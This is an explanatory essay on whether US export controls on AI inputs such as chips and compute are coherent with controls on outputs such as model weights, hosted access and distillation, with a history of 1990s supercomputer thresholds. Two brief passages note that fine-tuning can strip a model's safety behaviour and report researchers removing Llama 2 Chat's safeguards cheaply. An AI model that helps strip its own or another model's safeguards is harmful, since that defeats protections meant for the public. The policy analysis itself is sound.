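# Coherence between controls on AI inputs and controls on AI outputs

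## How AI capability is built and how export controls work

Export controls are laws that require sellers to get government permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Since 2022 the United States has used them to slow the development of advanced artificial intelligence in rival countries, especially China. Most of that effort has gone into input controls, which restrict the chips, chip-making equipment, design software and computing time that developers use to make or run AI. Output controls, which restrict what AI development produces, have been fewer and shorter-lived. They can cover a trained model, copies and derivatives of it, use of the model over the internet, or its answers.

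The gap between controls on AI inputs and controls on AI outputs may be an inconsistency, or it may exist only because physical goods are easier to stop at a border than files. Deciding which requires some knowledge of how AI models are built and how far export-control law extends.

### From the factory to the answer

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. During training a computer adjusts the weights, over and over, until the program performs well on its training data. The work takes data, algorithms, skilled people and computing power, which specialists call compute. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that compute is the easiest of these for a government to govern, because hardware is physical, countable and the product of very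 few suppliers. A single model passes through these stages on its way to a user:

| Stage | What changes hands | Free to copy? | Who can see it move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-making equipment | Machines | No | Maker, buyer, shippers, customs |
| Chip-design software | Program files | Yes, apart from technical locks | Vendor, for authorised copies |
| Chips | Processors | No | Designer, factory, distributors, customs; fewer people after a resale |
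| Data centre | Usually rented computing time | No | Operator |
| Training run | Data and instructions go in, weights come out | No | Developer and operator |
| Weights | A file | Yes | The holder, until publication or theft |
| Copies and derived models | More files | Yes | Often nobody |
| Hosted access | Requests and answers; the weights stay put | No, since each request uses computing time | Provider |
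| Model answers | Text, code, images | Yes | Provider, up to the moment of delivery |

Very few firms operate at the top of the chain. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, one Dutch company, ASML, made all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns on silicon. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, used those machines to make the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market in designing graphics processors for data centres. The lithography machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a buyer cannot quickly replace a supplier that turns it away. A step that a government can restrict because few suppliers control it is called a chokepoint. Chip design software is also an input, but it is a file that can be copied freely, so the problem of copying starts well before anyone has trained a model.

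Exporting chips creates records, and a government can require more of them. Under a licensing rule in the Federal Register (2026), exporters of certain AI chips to China must have an independent laboratory review every shipment before it leaves the United States. A file on a public website passes through no similar point where it could be inspected.

Training a leading model requires connecting tens of thousands of chips, normally in one place. Sastry and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling. Buildings on that scale are visible in satellite images, although an owner might hide one underground or inside another industrial site. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), two countries control about 90 per cent of frontier computing power. But satellite images cannot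 show who is using the chips or for what. Most AI developers rent computing power through remote access, sending instructions over a network to someone else's processors and receiving the results. The operator knows who pays, though the payer may not be the real user, and can cut off access by closing the connection.

The size of a training run is measured in arithmetic operations. A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, set its main reporting threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Sastry and colleagues point out that until that order, only the AI companies knew the specifics of their largest runs, and officials typically learned of a new model when the public did.

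A trained AI model is surprisingly portable. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July 2026 as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone may download its weights. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. If each of those numbers takes one byte, the model fills 2.8 terabytes and fits on a single consumer hard drive. A developer needs to guard its weights against hackers and its own insiders only until it publishes them.

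Sastry and colleagues rate trained models low on how easily an outsider can detect or quantify them, and only medium on how easily a holder can keep others out. But models score as high as chips on concentration of supply, because very few organisations can make the leading ones. A government that wanted to control weights would therefore have few organisations to monitor, but it would have to monitor them before the weights were released.

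After a model is released, people who obtain it can make new versions of it. They can compress it to run on cheaper hardware or fine-tune it, which means training it a little further. Either step takes far less computing than the original training run. Fine-tuning can also remove the safety behaviour the developer built in.

A hosted model, by contrast, stays on its provider's servers, and customers reach it through a website or an API, a programming interface for sending requests. The provider sees each account, request and answer, and can cut anyone off, but an account does not necessarily reveal its user's nationality. When the Commerce Department told the American developer Anthropic in June 2026 to keep two of its models from foreign persons unless it had a licence, the company replied that it could not separate out those users at short notice and switched the models off for everybody,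 according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Customers can store the answers they receive, sell them or use them to train another model. That last practice, called distillation, connects the end of the chain to the middle, because one company's output becomes another's training data.

### Compute spent once and compute spent on every use

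Developers spend computing power in two ways, and the difference matters for every control on the list. Training compute is the cost of producing the weights. Inference compute is the cost of running them to get answers. If training takes *T* operations, an average answer takes *c*, and users ask for *n* answers over the model's life, the total is

*C* = *T* + *n* × *c*.

The developer pays the training cost, *T*, once. Whoever operates the model pays the running cost, *n* × *c*, for as long as it is in use. A rival who downloads or steals the weights avoids *T* but still pays the full cost of running the model.

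That remaining burden depends on the use. Sastry and colleagues estimate that running one copy of a large model takes perhaps a few dozen chips, while training takes tens of thousands. As a rough check, Kimi K3's 2.8 terabytes of weights would just fit on 35 H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each, and working space would require some more. A mid-sized company or a well-funded criminal group could own that many.

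Serving a popular model to the public takes thousands of chips. Most AI computing goes to inference. Amazon's cloud business put the share at 90 per cent and Nvidia at 80 to 90 per cent, while Google said inference took 60 per cent of the energy it used for machine learning. Sastry and colleagues collected these estimates, which predate the chatbot boom, so they are better evidence that inference takes most of the computing than of its current share.

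More inference compute also improves the quality of a model's answers. An operator can run many copies of a model in parallel, generate a batch of candidate answers and keep the best, which can sometimes let a smaller model match a larger one. A rival with excellent weights but few chips can therefore make fewer attempts at each problem and serve fewer people. This hardly matters for some purposes. Somebody who wants one working cyberattack or one dangerous biological design may need to run only a few copies. Sastry and colleagues, who favour governing compute, concede that it works less well against small deployments, especially where the weights are easy to get. But a state that wants AI throughout its economy or its army needs to run a very large number of copies, so a shortage of chips limits it even if the weights are free.

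### The legal machinery

The main American export controls are the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. They mainly cover dual-use items, which BIS's official overview, *Part 730*, defines as items with civil uses as well as uses in the military, terrorism or weapons of mass destruction. AI chips are a clear example because the same processor can recommend films or help design a missile. Other governments keep their own lists. Japan added advanced lithography equipment to its list in July 2023, and the Netherlands did so in September 2024.

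An item can be "subject to" the regulations and still need no licence. The regulations cover nearly everything inside the United States and everything of US origin anywhere in the world, but only a small percentage of exports require an application to BIS. Whether one does depends first on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a classification number. According to *Policies and Regulations*, an archived BIS page, the first digit gives the category and the letter gives the type of item: 3 stands for electronics and 4 for computers, A for equipment, D for software and E for technology. So 3A090, the entry for advanced AI chips, covers electronic equipment. When BIS created 4E091 for model weights in 2025, it classified them as computer technology, a form of know-how. The exporter checks the number against the destination country. If that combination requires a licence and no exception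 applies, the exporter must apply to BIS, which can approve the application, refuse it or attach conditions.

Those conditions can make a licence for an input also control an output. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* describes one such condition for chips going to companies that rent out computing power. The applicant must verify that model weights trained on those chips will not pass to any end user the licence does not name, unless BIS agrees.

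Some licence requirements depend on how an item will be used or who will receive it, whether or not the item is on the list. Under an end-use control, a seller needs a licence if it knows that the buyer will use the item for a particular purpose, such as building a supercomputer in China. An end-user control works the same way for particular organisations, many of which BIS names on a public Entity List. Both controls depend on what the seller knows or ought to find out, so their effectiveness is limited by how well the seller investigates.

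The foreign-direct-product rule extends US export controls to goods that never enter the United States. Under BIS's *Part 734*, a chip made in Taiwan with no American parts still falls within US jurisdiction if an essential machine on the production line is itself the direct product of certain US technology or software, and the chip matches one of the advanced-computing entries on the control list. The rule applies to such chips whatever their destination. A separate rule covers foreign goods in which controlled American components make up more than 25 per cent of the value, or 10 per cent for a few embargoed destinations. For some chip-making equipment, the permitted share is zero. Because chip factories nearly everywhere depend on some American tools, the foreign-direct-product rule gives US law nearly worldwide reach.

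Sharing knowledge can also count as an export. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* includes the transfer of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which lawyers call a deemed export. Source code is the program text that humans write and read. The definition does not include object code, the translated form that a machine runs. Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, the transfer happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals the technology or source code, or receives it in speech or writing. If a Chinese engineer at a California laboratory reads a controlled design document, the laboratory has exported it to China. The older view is that no export occurs if the engineer uses a program without learning how it works, but lawyers now dispute whether that holds for hosted models.

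Under the published exclusion, unclassified technology and software fall outside the regulations once someone has made them available to the public without restrictions on further distribution. BIS expressly counts posting on an open website as publication. There are narrow exceptions, including some encryption software and computer files ready for use in making guns. The exclusion does not cover hardware, because hardware cannot be published. In practice, the holder of a file can often decide whether it stays controlled.

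BIS can impose a licence requirement on a single company without a new regulation by sending it an "is informed" letter that specifies which exports now need a licence. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023) explains that these letters can cover items that were not previously controlled. BIS sent such letters to chip companies before it issued its general chip rule in 2022. For foreign-made items, BIS can give notice orally and follow up in writing within two working days. The letters let BIS act quickly, but their drawback is that competitors selling similar products face no such requirement until they receive letters too.

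Controls on AI began with hardware on 7 October 2022, when BIS restricted advanced chips, computers containing them and some of the equipment for making them. In January 2025 BIS (2025) added a control on the weights of the most advanced unpublished models. It never enforced that control and has since rescinded it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter to restrict foreign access to Anthropic's hosted models. On 19 November 2026 BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) introduced a licence requirement for chips bound for foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries.

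An exporter needs a licence to sell advanced AI chips to a company headquartered in Shanghai, whether the company will use them in China or at a subsidiary abroad, and BIS may refuse to grant one. But if a developer in California trains a model on thousands of the same kind of chips and posts the weights on a public website, the Shanghai company can immediately download the weights without asking for permission and run them on chips it already has.

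## What it means for controls to be coherent, and for one of them to bind

Critics call it incoherent to restrict chips while leaving published weights unrestricted, but they mean different things by this. Some mean that the law treats similar things differently, others that buyers can easily get around it, and others that it does not serve the government's stated purpose. A set of controls can fail one of these tests and pass another, so each should be applied separately.

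### Three tests of coherence

Equal treatment requires the law to treat similar capabilities alike. The test is to take two items that would let the same buyer do roughly the same thing and compare what the law requires before each changes hands. The January 2025 control on model weights fails this test because BIS controlled an advanced model's weights only while they were unpublished, so two equally capable models could get opposite treatment. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), points out that a country in the rule's middle tier that trained a model on US-controlled chips could remove the weights from US control by publishing them.

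A control has no easy bypass if every way around it takes the buyer much more money or time than the blocked purchase would have. This can be tested by comparing the money and time needed for the easiest route to the same capability that requires no licence with what the buyer would have spent without the control. If a company that cannot buy chips can rent identical ones a week later at a similar price, the control has delayed it by a week.

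A control fits its stated aim when the transactions it allows and refuses match what the government says it wants. The American chip rule of January 2026, for example, opened a path for selling China Nvidia's H200 chips, which Washington had previously barred. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) called the result "strategically incoherent" because the Commerce Department accepted in the rule that such exports pose serious security risks and then set conditions for allowing them. In CFR's view, officials would probably block most or all sales if they applied the conditions faithfully, but would leave the original worries unaddressed if they applied them loosely. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) calculated that China could acquire almost 900,000 H200-equivalent chips, over twice the expected output of Chinese factories that year.

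The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* notes that interest in Congress in restricting remote access was growing in the same month, and finds the signals mixed. Restricting remote access while allowing chip sales is also odd on practical grounds, since an operator can end a rental at any time but nobody can recall a chip already sold. Still, governments often have several aims at once. Sastry and colleagues report an argument that Washington would have done better to keep China reliant on supply chains that democracies dominate, and some chip sales make sense on that view. Controls can be called incoherent only where the government has stated its aim precisely enough to rule something out.

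Suppose a government wants to stop a rival state from running AI throughout its economy. It licenses chips strictly but does not restrict published weights. This regime fails on equal treatment because it lets the rival download a finished model but not buy the hardware to train one. It can still pass the bypass test, because downloading weights does not supply the chips needed to run them across an economy. Conversely, a government could require identical licences for chips and weights, which would satisfy equal treatment, and still fail the bypass test if one copy of the weights leaked.

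Unequal treatment harms security only if it gives a rival a cheaper route. Companies have more reason to object to it, because the chipmaker loses sales while the publisher of weights does not.

### Why chips and files might deserve different rules

The best-known case for treating AI inputs and outputs differently comes from Sastry and colleagues. They argue that compute is governable because an authority can detect it, exclude people from it, quantify it, and find its few suppliers. They rate compute high on all four properties and trained models equally high only on the last. Critics have disputed each of the four.

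A leading training cluster is hard to hide in one place but easier to hide when split across fifty, because detection depends on size. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) considers developers who arrange their hardware to escape registration and monitoring. Its suggested remedies include whistleblowing, chip tracking, forensic accounting, and registration thresholds that count a cluster's memory as well as its speed. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish training across several clusters from training on computers that a community contributes, and warn that both make training harder to detect and shut down. They still think export controls remain relevant. That seems right, because a developer who scatters 20,000 chips must still acquire them. Distributed training therefore weakens rules that depend on finding data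 centres more than rules that apply at the point of sale.

Even in a known data centre, it may be hard to identify what work is being done. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that software can distinguish AI training from other jobs with 95 per cent accuracy when operators cooperate. Nobody has systematically tested it on operators who disguise their work.

Excludability means being able to keep people from using something. While one person is using a chip's full capacity nobody else can, and whoever holds the chip can disconnect it. Removing the original of a published file, by contrast, leaves every copy in place. But a seller's power to exclude weakens once the chip has shipped. According to Ansari, chip controls rely on somebody being able to confirm the end use after the sale, catch diversion through third countries, and stop the buyer from renting equivalent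 power or pooling weaker chips. The controls themselves provide none of this. Sastry and colleagues concede that smugglers and cloud customers were already getting round the American rules by early 2024. This evasion is limited in scale because a smuggler has to move every chip, whereas one leaked copy of a model's weights can supply everybody.

Officials can count chips and look up their speed, memory and bandwidth, but they rely on developers for the compute totals of training runs. Ansari found no independent technical check on those totals in the European, American or British arrangements. A deeper problem is that the same amount of compute produces more capable models each year. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls between 3-fold and 60-fold annually. A model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today would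 take about 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> in a year's time at the slow end of that range, and 1.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> at the fast end. Regulators would have to keep lowering their thresholds, and eventually a dangerous training run might fit on hardware that nobody monitors.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, is the usual example. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing resources, but points out that DeepSeek still released a highly competitive open-weight model for far less money than its American competitors spent. It credits better memory management and synthetic (computer-generated) training data. According to *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), only very tight caps on compute would dramatically slow such improvements.

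Sastry and colleagues offer the partial answer that efficiency gains help the leader too, so as long as larger training runs keep producing better models, whoever has the most chips is likely to stay in front. This should reassure a government that wants to stay ahead, but not one that wants to keep a fixed, dangerous ability out of reach. The argument also doesn't cover specialised models, which can excel with little computing. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train.

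Controls that rely on the concentration of suppliers may reduce it, because a country that cannot buy chips has a strong reason to learn to make them. Chatham House cites Huawei's Mate60 Pro, a 2023 phone developed despite export controls on 5G technology. It is uncertain how much of China's progress the controls caused, since China was working towards its own chip supply long before 2022, as some of the commentators in Sastry and colleagues observe. Ansari adds that production may not stay concentrated long enough for meters built into chips, which could verify how buyers use them, to become widespread. The meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely.

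Even after these objections, chips remain much easier to control than files, which is a good reason to start with chips. But it doesn't justify ignoring weights before publication, when only a few companies hold them. Sastry and colleagues themselves argue that governments must act earlier, during development, because small deployments are so hard to find. The same reasoning supports acting before a developer releases the weights.

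### Routes, inputs and the binding control

In computer security, *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) puts an attacker's goal at the top of a diagram and the ways of achieving it underneath. To open a safe, a thief can pick the lock, cut through the door or learn the combination. These are "or" branches, so the burglary costs as much as the cheapest one. Steps that are all required are "and" branches, and Schneier adds up their costs. For example, to overhear the combination, the thief must listen to a conversation and also get the owner to say the numbers.

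Time works a little differently from money. A rival can gather chips, data and staff simultaneously, and then the scarcest input sets the date. If *t* is the time the rival takes to reach a capability,

*t* = the minimum, over all routes, of the maximum, over the inputs to that route, of (amount needed ÷ amount available per quarter).

The slowest input on each route sets that route's delay, and the shortest of these delays is the overall delay. If one step cannot begin until another ends, their times add up, as the burglar's costs do.

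The binding control is the one that would most change what a rival can do if it were loosened or tightened while the others stayed fixed. To find it, an analyst can calculate *t* with every control in place, then recalculate it after loosening each control on its own, and again after tightening each one.

Development economics has a similar idea. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) advised governments with limited political capital to drop long lists of reforms and concentrate on the constraint whose removal would have the largest direct effect. That constraint may not be the most severe distortion. For example, a country that taxes foreign borrowing very heavily may gain almost nothing from abolishing the tax if it lacks demand for investment. Similarly, the strictest export control may not be the binding one.

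Hausmann and colleagues also warn that constraints interact, so removing one can worsen the effects of another. With export controls, the most common interaction is between substitutes. Suppose two companies hold equally good models, and a rival could steal the weights from either. Securing only one company would achieve nothing, because the rival could steal from the other. Testing one safeguard at a time would therefore show no benefit from either, even though securing both companies might set the rival back by years.

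A rival will also change its plans in response. Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2009), in *Interdicting a Nuclear-Weapons Project*, modelled this for an imaginary country secretly building a bomb. The project had about 200 tasks and three possible ways to enrich uranium. An opposing government could delay a few tasks, and the country could then see the delays and switch to its fastest remaining plan. Without any delays, the project took 260 weeks. Delaying two well-chosen tasks extended it to 348 weeks, or 356 if the country didn't notice. Adapting saved only eight weeks because all three enrichment methods required a step called cascade loading, which the opponent had delayed. The costs in the model are fictitious, but the same reasoning applies elsewhere, so a step that every route shares is a good place to apply a control.

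Brown and colleagues also considered a case in which the country had enriched uranium from the start. It still needed 208 weeks, because it had to build the facilities for turning uranium into weapons. Model weights are also useless without equipment, but a rival that already has a suitable data centre can use downloaded weights almost at once.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A target model needs 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, and a rival's chips supply 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations a quarter, so training from scratch takes five quarters. Distillation from a stronger model needs 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a fourth as many, and takes 1.25 quarters. A tighter chip control would halve the rival's supply and double both times.

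| Route to the model | Training time with full computing power | Training time with half |
|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | 5 quarters | 10 quarters |
| Distillation | 1.25 quarters | 2.5 quarters |
| Downloading published weights | 0 | 0 |

Suppose first that nobody has published the weights, and that the controlling government has both halved the rival's chips and found a way to stop distillation. The rival then needs ten quarters. If the government restores the chips, the time falls to five quarters. If it permits distillation instead, the time falls to 2.5. The control on distillation binds, because distillation cuts the time by a factor of four, while the chip control only doubles it. If distillation cut the time by a factor of only 1.5, to about 6.7 quarters, the chip control would bind. Which control binds therefore depends on how much time distillation saves, and that has to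 be measured.

Distillation also requires answers from the stronger model. If that model's provider closes suspicious accounts quickly, the rival might need three quarters to collect enough answers. Distillation would then take three quarters in total, provided the rival can train as the answers come in. Halving the rival's chips would lengthen the computing from 1.25 quarters to 2.5 but would not change the finishing date, because collecting the answers would still take longer.

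Better algorithms could change all these dates. If they cut the computing power needed for training threefold in a year, a rival that waited a year would then train for 1.7 quarters and finish later than if it had started immediately. If they cut it sixtyfold, the rival would train for about a week after waiting and finish almost a quarter earlier than if it had started immediately.

Once somebody publishes the weights, the rival's chips limit only how many users it can serve. If one copy of the model occupies 40 chips and handles 500 people at a time, a rival with 40,000 chips can run 1,000 copies and serve 500,000 people at once. Halving its chips halves that number. Publication also weakens the chip control indirectly, because the rival no longer needs to spend five quarters training the model and can use its chips during that time to serve users or try to train something better.

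### Different aims, different adversaries

In Schneier's account, the attacker's money, skill and willingness to take risks determine which branches of an attack tree deserve attention. The same is true of export controls, where the controlling government's aim also matters.

If a government wants to keep a lead over a state laboratory, delay is the right measure. In an example with invented numbers, the leader releases a better model every four quarters. A rival that takes five quarters to match each model is always behind, while one that takes 1.25 quarters has an equal model for most of the time before the next release. A state laboratory has the money and skill to try every route to a matching model, including theft, so the binding control is likely to be the one on the fastest route. Publishing a model's weights gives away the lead in that model, but the leader may keep its advantage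 in the next one, where a larger stock of chips matters.

An army may not need to match the leader. If it wants software that sorts drone footage, last year's published model might be good enough, in which case no control on training or distillation will affect it. Whether the chip control binds then depends on how many copies the army wants to run. If it wants AI in every unit, the control probably binds, unless small models are good enough. A single planning tool at headquarters needs so few chips that an export-control agency has little hope of keeping them from a state. Sastry and colleagues make a similar concession about specialised military systems that use little compute, which they expect to need other kinds of regulation. A foreign hosted model is less useful to an army, because the provider stays in control of it.

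The training times in the table are irrelevant to a small criminal group. Sastry and colleagues estimated in 2024 that renting enough computing for 10<sup>26</sup> operations would cost at least $100 million, so the group will not train a leading model. It does not need to, since one working copy or one account may be enough. If a sufficiently capable model is available for download, chip controls offer almost no protection, and safety training offers little more. Sastry and colleagues describe researchers who removed the safeguards from Meta's open-weight Llama 2 Chat with $200 and a single graphics processor. The control on publishing the weights is the one that binds in this case, if anyone imposes it in time. If no published model can do what the group wants, it must steal weights or use a hosted model, and its success depends on how well the developer guards its files and checks its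 customers.

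## Supercomputer limits in the 1990s and the test of controllability

The United States restricted exports of computing power long before anyone trained a large AI model. Until the mid-1980s it required licences for nearly all computers going to communist countries. It then concentrated on the fastest ones, which it associated with nuclear weapons, code-breaking and hunting submarines. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) found few Cold War cases in which a hostile country had secretly obtained and used a Western supercomputer. But ordinary computers were catching up, and between 1994 and 2002 the government raised its performance limit almost a thousandfold.

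### A number for each computer and a tier for each country

In 1984 the United States and Japan agreed to coordinate their sales of supercomputers. At first they worked from a list of about ten machines, and manufacturers complained that decisions under the agreement's unpublished terms were arbitrary. In 1991 the two governments replaced the list with a threshold of 195 MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. MTOPS was the unit of composite theoretical performance (CTP), a score that anyone could calculate from a computer's hardware without running a program. The formula ignored memory and took little account of how quickly processors could exchange data, so two computers with equal scores could be good for very different things.

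The Bureau of Export Administration's (now BIS) *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) sorted every country into one of four tiers. Tier 1, which included Western Europe and Japan, could buy any computer without an individual licence. Tier 2, which included South Korea and Poland, could buy computers of up to 10,000 MTOPS. Tier 3, which included China, India and Russia, had a limit of 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military ones. Tier 4, made up of countries that Washington accused of supporting terrorism, such as Iran and North Korea, could buy almost nothing.

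The bureau gave reasons for two of these numbers. It expected computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS to be widely available within two years, and it had found a significant number of strategic uses at 10,000 MTOPS and above. The lower figure was based on what buyers could get anyway, and the higher one on what armed forces needed. The year before, Goodman and his co-authors had built a method on that distinction in a study for the Commerce and Defense Departments.

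### The lower and upper bounds

The method rests on three premises: some important military problems require very fast computers, some countries of concern have the skill to work on those problems, and the computers have features that make them possible to control. If either of the first two is false, a control serves no purpose, and if the third is false, it cannot work.

Goodman and colleagues used these premises to find a range of defensible thresholds. The lower bound, *L*, is

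*L* = max(*U*, *F*),

where *U* is the performance of the most powerful computer that authorities cannot keep from a determined buyer, and *F* is that of the most powerful computer that countries of concern already make or can buy from suppliers outside the control. *F* measures foreign availability. A threshold below *L* burdens exporters without denying anybody anything.

To find the upper bound, the researchers asked engineers for the least powerful computer that could usefully do each military job. The answer often depended on speed, since a missile detection system is useless if it takes an hour. Export controls on hardware can no longer prevent jobs that need less computing than *L*. The upper bound is the smallest requirement still above *L*, because any higher threshold would allow a job that the government could have prevented. As *L* rises past the requirement for each job, the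 control loses its justification for that job. Requirements can also fall below *L* as programmers find more efficient ways to solve the same problem.

In mid-1995 the lower bound was about 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. One group of military uses, including some radar imaging and the development of acoustic sensors, began at about 7,000. Another, including military weather forecasting, began at 10,000. A threshold between 5,000 and 7,000 was therefore defensible at the time, but Goodman and colleagues expected the lower bound to reach 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade.

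They used judgement to estimate *U*, considering a computer's size, age and price, how many the manufacturer had sold and through whom, and how easily an owner could make it faster. Silicon Graphics's Challenge computers did badly on most of these criteria. Thousands were in use, and dealers had sold many of them. In 1994 a two-processor version of one model cost $128,000 and an 18-processor version $1.2 million, and an owner could turn the first into the second by inserting more boards. The company was confident it knew where nearly all its cabinets were, but it could not know how powerful the computers inside them had become.

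Goodman and colleagues treated such models as uncontrollable two years after the first shipment, by which time a second-hand market would exist. They admitted that one year might be more realistic for some models, in which case a threshold of 5,000 to 7,000 would have started to go out of date in 1996. Officials never settled on definitions. In 2000 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress, complained in its testimony *Export Controls* that no law or regulation defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable", the terms the government was using to justify its thresholds.

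Foreign-made computers mattered less to the lower bound, because Indian, Chinese and Russian computers were slower than the Western ones that the study classed as uncontrollable, and they increasingly depended on Western processors. The controls had still encouraged a new supplier in India. The country had bought an American Cray supercomputer for its weather bureau in 1986, but the conditions of sale kept other scientists from using it. Frustrated by these restrictions and the price, Indian institutes built their own computers from commercially available processors. By 1995 they had installed more than 30 machines from the best-known series, some of them in Canada, Germany and Russia.

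### Why the limits kept moving

The table shows the main changes for tier 3 countries. The figures for 1991 and 1994 come from Goodman and colleagues. In those years, the figure defined a supercomputer and triggered special safeguards that varied by country. The later figures come from the 1996 rule and from the Bureau of Export Administration's rules of March 2000, October 2000, January 2001 and March 2002.

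| Date | Limit in MTOPS | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | Replaced the list of named machines |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | |
| January 1996 | 7,000 civilian, 2,000 military | Four tiers introduced; tier 2 limit 10,000 |
| March 2000 | 20,000 civilian | Tier 2 limit 33,000 |
| October 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers | Tier 2 limit 45,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Tier 2 merged into tier 1 |
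| March 2002 | 190,000 | |

From early 1994 to March 2002 the limit doubled about every ten months. One reason was the speed of processors made for the mass market. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) mentions a processor due that autumn with a score of 6,100 MTOPS, four times the performance that defined a supercomputer in 1994. The government set the limit of 28,000 MTOPS just above the expected score of an eight-processor computer that manufacturers planned to sell widely in early 2001.

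The other reason was clustering, linking ordinary computers to work on one problem. In 1995 Goodman and colleagues accepted that nobody could control clusters, since every part was on open sale and the software was free. But they did not base the lower bound on clusters. Clusters were good at work that divides into independent pieces, such as trying every possible key to a code. They were much worse at weather prediction, where processors must keep exchanging data, because ordinary network links were ten to a hundred times worse than those inside a supercomputer. In tests the study cites, few programs gained much speed beyond about a dozen machines.

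By May 1999 a Commerce Department advisory committee was reporting that clusters built from readily available parts scored up to about 70,000 MTOPS. GAO compared that figure with the limit of 28,000 and concluded that controlling individual computers was ineffective. Officials disagreed about how well a cluster's score reflected its usefulness. Staff at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory told GAO that clusters were harder to operate than to build. A Defense Department analysis of October 2001 found that a cluster did not match a single high-performance computer, while the State Department maintained that clustering had made effective control impossible. Each position is reasonable for some kinds of work, but officials could not tell from a single score which kind a buyer planned to do.

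GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) criticised the government for moving too fast. The White House had justified the new limit of 190,000 MTOPS by predicting that ten companies would soon be selling 32-processor servers with about that performance. GAO contacted all ten and found that only one, Unisys, was making them. The prediction had come from the computer industry, which wanted the higher limit, and the Commerce Department had not formally studied foreign availability. Although clusters had weakened the old limit, the new one would let tier 3 countries buy finished machines that they had found difficult to build themselves.

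Experts had warned from the start that thresholds would become outdated. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) called fixed limits for supercomputers obsolete and discussed indexing them instead. Goodman and colleagues recommended a review at least once a year, because governments tended to wait for intense industry pressure before acting. Officials did not review some thresholds at all. In *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), BIS acknowledged that officials had "repeatedly overlooked" a figure of 500 MTOPS in the rules for processing licence applications, although they had raised the main limit several times. Another entry, used for anti-terrorism controls, still had a threshold of 6 MTOPS, roughly the performance of an Intel 386 chip from the 1980s.

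In April 2006 BIS also replaced the metric. CTP counted arithmetic on short numbers, which cheap processors did well for multimedia, so it could overstate their scientific usefulness by as much as a factor of two. The new measure, adjusted peak performance, counts only high-precision arithmetic. It multiplies the peak speed of vector processors, which specialise in applying one instruction to many numbers at once, by 0.9, and that of other processors by 0.3. The new threshold was 0.75 weighted teraflops (trillions of high-precision operations a second), so it covered vector computers with peak speeds above about 0.83 teraflops and ordinary clusters with peak speeds above 2.5.

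BIS chose this threshold partly because Chinese clusters built from ordinary parts were already among the world's 500 fastest computers. The new formula was better at separating specialised machines from common ones, but the threshold still became outdated. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the group of governments that coordinates these lists, agreed to raise it in 2009, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*, and again in 2015.

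### What the limits kept from foreign militaries

The usual justification for the controls was nuclear weapons, but Goodman and colleagues found that computers had never been the main obstacle to building a first bomb. American scientists designed theirs with mechanical calculators, and people with the same expertise could do so again. More advanced designs needed data from nuclear tests and a computer of at least 1,500 MTOPS, a level already below the lower bound. Without the test data, no computer available in 1995 was likely to be enough. The controls therefore made no difference to a country that lacked the data or the expertise.

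Aircraft design was similar. Lockheed used an IBM computer rated at 189 MTOPS for the F-117A stealth aircraft, and its senior scientists thought a machine rated at 0.8 MTOPS would have been just enough. Other countries had more difficulty with advanced materials than with computing. The F-22 fighter did need a supercomputer, but the one its designers used was rated at 958 MTOPS, far below what buyers could easily obtain by 1995. Much of the effort in using large parallel computers went into writing software that made the processors work together efficiently, and hardware controls could not prevent a country from paying programmers to write it.

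Faster computers did help countries that already had nuclear weapons. Goodman and colleagues thought that controls could slow these countries in improving their designs and make them less confident in weapons they could not test. In 2001 the US National Nuclear Security Administration concluded that computers with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS or more would be of significant use to China's weapons designers. But by then manufacturers expected a four-processor computer to score about 24,000, so the lower bound of controllability had passed the level at which computers became significantly useful to those designers.

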